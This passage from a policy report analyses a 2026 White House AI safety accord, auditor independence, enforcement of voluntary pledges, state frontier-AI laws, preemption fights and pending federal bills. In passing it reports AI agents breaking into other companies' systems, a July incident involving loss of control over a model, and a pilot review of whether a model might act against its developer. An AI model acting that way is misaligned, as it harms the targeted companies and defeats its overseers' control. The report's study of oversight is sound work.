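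The accord calls for checking whether controls are "operating as intended", which would take something like a Type 2 report. If a company adopts its standards on 31 January, even a three-month audit period would run to the end of April, more than two months after the task force's report is due. An auditor could examine older controls sooner, but the task force will probably have to report on the accord without a full audit of the new standards.

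The last step is **publication**, which the accord does not require. Companies share most technology security audits only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential. A company has good reason to hide the details of a weakness, but it could safely publish the auditor's name and opinion, the criteria and the areas examined.

Anthropic (2025) tried a version of the whole process before the accord. Its pilot report examined whether its Claude Opus 4 model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, each reviewed the report's argument, and the company published both reviews with some redactions. It stopped adding evidence on 20 August and finished the report 67 days later, on 26 October. The pilot gave outsiders a judgment by someone other than the developer, but it covered only one model and one kind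 of risk, and the developer chose the reviewer and the timing.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company also selects its own auditor. The best evidence that this is risky comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

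The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Pollution audits are also easier to recheck than AI audits, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The six signers could still copy the payment method, even if AI audits remain harder to recheck. They could pay into a fund, and an independent body could use the money to pay auditors it assigns from an approved list.

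Some auditors also want rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, argued that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of auditors a "giant loophole". Both writers would gain from stricter rules, but the worry about undercutting is sound. If every auditor's certificate looks the same to investors and the public, a company has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

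### Whether a broken promise can bring a lawsuit

Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may break the law if it tells customers or investors that it is complying.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

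The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way before. From 2000, American companies could choose to tell the Commerce Department that they would follow privacy principles negotiated with the European Union, and the FTC brought cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle a case that included a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. Google paid because it was already under an FTC order. A first offense often leads only to such an order, and large fines follow if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

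As with the 2023 commitments, the most specific promises are the easiest to enforce. A company that has no auditor on 1 January but still advertises that it complies with the accord is making a false statement of fact. If it instead admits missing the date, the FTC would have to show that the original promise was misleading, for example because the company never intended to keep it. A claim to have "robust" controls is probably too vague to prove false, and a company that only agreed to "aim" for a board meeting would have a defense if none took place.

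Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing involving AI, Reuters reported. Ferguson chairs the FTC and leads the task force's law enforcement committee, so he has a role both in carrying out the accord and in punishing companies that misrepresent their compliance. A case against a signer would embarrass the White House, which presented the accord as a success. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws and don't have to worry about embarrassing the White House.

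Officials can also enforce vague promises selectively. In an October SEC filing, Anthropic warned that its political engagement could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted" through investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions (Rahman, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Such filings must list many unlikely risks, so the warning is not evidence that anyone plans to target Anthropic. But precise promises would protect companies too, because they would make it harder for an official to accuse one signer of a breach and ignore the same conduct by another.

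Investors may have a stronger case than customers. Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic are listed companies, so their shareholders can sue over important false statements. They usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement cost them money. Buyers of newly registered shares do not have to prove that the company knew if the false statement was in its registration statement.

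Courts have treated general and specific safety claims differently. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a health insurer because its statements about having compliance policies were too generic for investors to rely on. But in 2012 a federal judge let shareholders sue Massey Energy, which had repeatedly praised its safety record before an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a 737 MAX crashed, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. If an AI company told investors that its auditor had found no serious problems when the auditor had found several, its case would be much more like Boeing's than Cigna's.

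These laws give companies a reason to describe their controls honestly, but they do not require the controls to be good. They may discourage specific promises, because a lawyer who wants to avoid a lawsuit will prefer "appropriate monitoring" to "a daily review of every agent's network activity". The internal standards due on 31 January could be vague for this reason.

The government could avoid much of this difficulty by writing the accord's promises into its own contracts. The accord is not itself a contract, even though the task force calls it a "memorandum of understanding", because the companies got no payment or other clear benefit in return for their promises. But several signers sell AI to federal agencies, which could make an annual audit a condition of purchase. A supplier that lied about meeting an important condition in order to get paid could then owe three times the government's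 losses under the False Claims Act. The audit requirement would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

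## What legislators did after the meetings

A law can cover every frontier developer, unlike a condition in a government contract, but the accord leaves legislation for later. Between September 2023 and December 2026, members of Congress heard from well over a hundred AI experts and published two long reports, but Congress passed no law on how companies develop or release frontier models. Three states passed such laws.

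### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized the Senate's AI forums with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes off-the-record briefings, including the first classified one on AI for all senators, followed by nine forums in the fall of 2023. More than 150 experts took part, according to WFDD's *Bipartisan group of senators unveils plan to tackle artificial intelligence*.

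The organizers kept the press and public out but published written statements from the guests. At the first forum, senators submitted written questions instead of questioning the executives directly. Josh Hawley did not attend, objecting that the Senate was taking private advice from companies it should regulate.

Schumer asked the guests at that forum whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. The question was easy to agree on because it left open what the government should do. The guests disagreed on harder questions, such as whether to create a new agency and whether companies should let people download powerful models.

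The four senators published their "roadmap" on 15 May 2024. Its priorities followed the themes of the later forums, including innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy and national security. The most specific recommendation was to raise spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year by 2026. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) gives this as an annual figure, though some news reports described it as $32 billion over three years. The figure came from a 2021 proposal by a national security commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024).

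On regulation, the roadmap mostly listed subjects for committees to consider, and a committee could follow most of this advice just by discussing them. The law firm Mintz later wrote that the congressional working groups had called for "substantive and sweeping regulations", but The Hill's description of the document as light on specific rules is more accurate.

| What the roadmap wanted | What had happened by late 2026 |
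|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | Congress came nowhere near it |
| The CREATE AI Act, to give researchers a permanent shared supply of computing power and data | The bill did not pass, but a smaller pilot continued |
| Action on sexual images made or shared without consent | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 |
| Better use of AI in defense and intelligence | Annual defense bills included some provisions |
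| Consideration of safety rules for powerful models | No federal law |

The funding package that Congress took up in January 2026 included $8.75 billion for the National Science Foundation, $30 million of it for the research pilot, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Even if the foundation spent its whole budget on AI, it would reach little more than a quarter of the roadmap's target. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, so the pilot's $30 million was about 7 percent of the yearly amount.

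The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025 after nearly unanimous votes in Congress (Tikhonovsky, *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*). It was the only enacted bill on the selective list in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Its lead sponsors in the Senate, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not organized the forums. The bill was narrow, the harm had identifiable victims, and no powerful industry was asking to publish such images. These advantages probably helped it pass more than the roadmap did.

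### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed their own task force in February 2024. It had 12 members from each party, with Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations on subjects including the government's own use of AI, data privacy and the preemption of state laws.

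Representative Anna Eshoo told Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) that the CREATE AI Act was mentioned throughout, but the bill failed in that Congress and had still not passed in 2026. On preemption, the task force explained that Congress could set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not, and it recommended more study instead of choosing one. By late February 2025, members of the new Congress had introduced 13 AI bills, most of them on narrow problems, according to Mintz's *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, as Congress Considers AI Legislation* (2025).

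In September 2026, Johnson called the task force's recommendations obsolete. He had a point, since its members wrote them before AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. But Congress still had not chosen between a minimum and a maximum, and faster models do not change that choice. Task force members also kept working on AI. Obernolte wrote the main House bill on frontier models with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and Lieu joined the Republican Nathaniel Moran on a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

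### 29 September in the Senate

On the morning of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting. The bill was so new that it did not yet have a number.

Warner wanted an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The accord signed that afternoon sets no minimum period for access before release and no deadline for reporting incidents.

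Warner's earlier bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have made government testing mandatory but left incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The new bill, which followed a summer of such disclosures, makes both mandatory.

Warner said he had pared the request down as far as possible and had not met a senator from either party who thought Congress could wait. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of a broader approach to keeping AI under control.

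Ted Cruz objected that the board and the Commerce Department would have too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as a race with China. He told the Senate that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", Roll Call reported.

The complaint about haste was reasonable, because no committee had examined Warner's new text. But Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune, and they had not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the bill's likely terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the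 company could challenge the decision in federal court, which fits Cruz's wish to give judges a role. The bill would also override state AI laws.

In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that this was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that it might appear within a week, but it did not. Cruz had already canceled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The negotiators also disagreed over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

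Mandatory testing had some Republican support. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley argued for testing again in The Washington Post on the day of the lunch.

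Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### How three states turned promises into duties

The state laws that worry Cruz include three on frontier models, from California, New York and Illinois. These three require the largest developers to follow practices that companies had adopted voluntarily.

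| Practice | Voluntary version | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
| Reporting on a new model | The White House commitments of 2023 | California, no later than the model's release |
| Telling officials about serious incidents | General promises to share information about risks | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours |
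| Hiring an outside auditor | The accord of September 2026 | Illinois, every year from 2028 |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House lunch. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and protect employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

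The law closes some of the gaps in the voluntary promises. A company that released a model in California today without the promised report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would probably be breaking the law. It is less certain that Google's late report on its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro would break it, because sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release under the law.

SB 53 leaves other gaps. Each company still chooses its own danger thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments, and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company that faces the strictest duties.

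New York's RAISE Act sets a similar revenue cutoff and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Two months after SB 315 was signed, the signers of the White House accord promised to hire auditors. The accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 is earlier than Illinois's, but the Illinois requirement carries a penalty.

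These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and none of the three gives state officials a general power to approve models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared state bills with the European Union's AI Act and companies' own frameworks, and found broad agreement on the outlines but continuing disputes over definitions and scope. Definitions and scope matter when a developer has to decide whether it must report the same escaped agent in California, New York and Illinois.

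### Preemption as the main bargaining item

Companies want one national rule instead of up to fifty, and only Congress can give it to them. Legislators who want strict federal standards can therefore offer to preempt state laws if companies accept those standards. This offer is more valuable when states have passed laws, because companies otherwise have little reason to make concessions for preemption.

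In 2025, Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering a federal standard. On 22 May, the House voted 215–214 for a budget package that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. Their deal collapsed, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had failed.

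Cruz soon promised to revive the ban, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. In December 2025 Republicans dropped another attempt at a ban from the annual defense bill. Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, described in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A President cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on measures such as Justice Department lawsuits. It also asked for a legislative plan, which the White House published in March 2026. Warner said in his office's *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that the plan "lacks significant substance".

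In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan made the first serious offer of federal AI rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Their draft Great American AI Act would have required transparency, incident reporting and outside verification, and suspended many state laws on AI development for three years. States could still have regulated how people used AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the federal requirements with the state versions. Trahan's office said the three state frontier AI laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards, but Roll Call (2026) noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

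*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a similar proposal that OpenAI made that month under the name "reverse federalism". Under this proposal, Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI would get uniform rules without having to argue that the states had regulated badly.

Safety groups objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they had narrowed the preemption clause to match the federal duties. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but would leave in place their laws protecting children and most other AI rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER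 Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praising the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

By September, critics were demanding more in exchange for federal preemption of state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, urged the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

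The latest version of the FRONTIER Act no longer preempts stronger state laws, and Obernolte, its Republican coauthor, is no longer formally attached to it. Trahan says she is still talking with him, so the two changes may not be connected. The bill had three sponsors from each party in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Winning back Republican votes will probably require a new concession on state law.

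### The federal bills of December 2026

The table compares the accord with the main federal proposals. It is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and Stan's account of the Senate negotiations.

| | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | An auditor chosen by the company | None | Unaffected |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Yes, for dangerous models | Survive |
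| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, for unacceptably dangerous models | Survive |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Still in dispute in September | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overridden |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how such a system might work in practice. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

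1. **Every frontier developer**, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report on each new model it deployed and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
2. **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, obey it and pay for an annual audit. They would publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.
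3. **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed verification organization with access to their records at any time.

Unlike the accord, the bill tries to keep the outside verification organizations independent. A Commerce Department official would license them, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether they had become too close to the industry. Fines for violations would be up to $1 million a day, so ignoring one duty for a month could cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

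Under the revenue test, a company that spent billions of dollars on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the first group, with no framework or audit, even though its unreleased models might be among the most dangerous.

The standard for verification is also loose. The organization would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under that test, someone who expected AI to cure many diseases could accept a large risk.

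The bill sets a lower bar for reporting an incident than for suspending a model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, companies would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the June draft, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm. Loss of control over a model is one of them, so OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in. To suspend a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The July incident caused far less, so a suspension would have required convincing evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

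Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September he wanted the law to require independent monitors for all AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill goes further and requires a license for each advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues think a licensing law would formalize what the Trump administration already does. Trump's June executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing system. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that officials were reviewing models unpredictably and by unclear standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration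 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing law would at least give companies published criteria, though it would also let officials delay harmless models.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. The draft contains several measures that the accord lacks. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The federal testing center could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of AI research.

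Emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would take effect in the summer of 2028. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Amodei's September warning concerned the next six to twelve months.

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a new Cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

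### What changes in January 2027

None of these bills is likely to pass in its current form, because unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before then, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Both can be read as opening positions for the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning the November elections.

Johnson, the only legislator reported at the September lunch, will no longer be Speaker. If Trump invites the next Speaker, most likely Jeffries, to a future meeting, it will include a Democrat who controls which bills reach the House floor. Jeffries has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. Cantwell, a skeptic of preemption, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and would then decide which AI bills it considers. Thom Tillis, the Republican who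 hoped the industry would write rules for Congress to adopt, is retiring.

Trump still chooses the guests, and nothing obliges him to include Democrats. He can also veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but they will need some Republican support to pass a law. The main thing they can offer in return is still preemption, which all three of their December bills reject.

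### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

The Biden administration called the 2023 commitments a first step toward binding obligations. More than three years later, there is still no federal law on frontier models, and Johnson answered a question about legislation in September 2026 by praising the accord. This is consistent with the theory that pledges delay legislation.

However, Congress is slow even on issues where there is no comparable pledge. Members have argued for years over two broad bills on children's online safety, KOSA and COPPA 2.0, and disagreements over preemption and enforcement were still delaying them in December 2025. Those disagreements, together with Republican leaders' dislike of regulation, are enough to explain most of the delay on AI. The accord also did not stop legislators from writing stricter bills. Rep. Sara Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act as a way to ensure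 that safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The legislation itself contains more direct evidence that pledges lay the groundwork for laws. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. They required the practice by law 16 months after the Seoul summit. The FRONTIER Act has the same kind of framework and directs developers to draw on widely accepted industry methods. Public appeals can also lead to legislation. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July employee letter. The act would have the federal testing center track how well AI does AI research.

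A law based on voluntary practices can also inherit their limits. In 2024, California legislators passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the attorney general to sue over serious harm. Newsom vetoed it, then a year later signed SB 53, which is based on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Existing practice probably made SB 53 easier to pass, but it also gave companies much influence over what the law would require.

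A company can try to shape the law more openly by writing the bill. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger rules. If Congress had passed the draft quickly, it might have considered the subject closed before Amodei published the stricter November proposals six weeks later.
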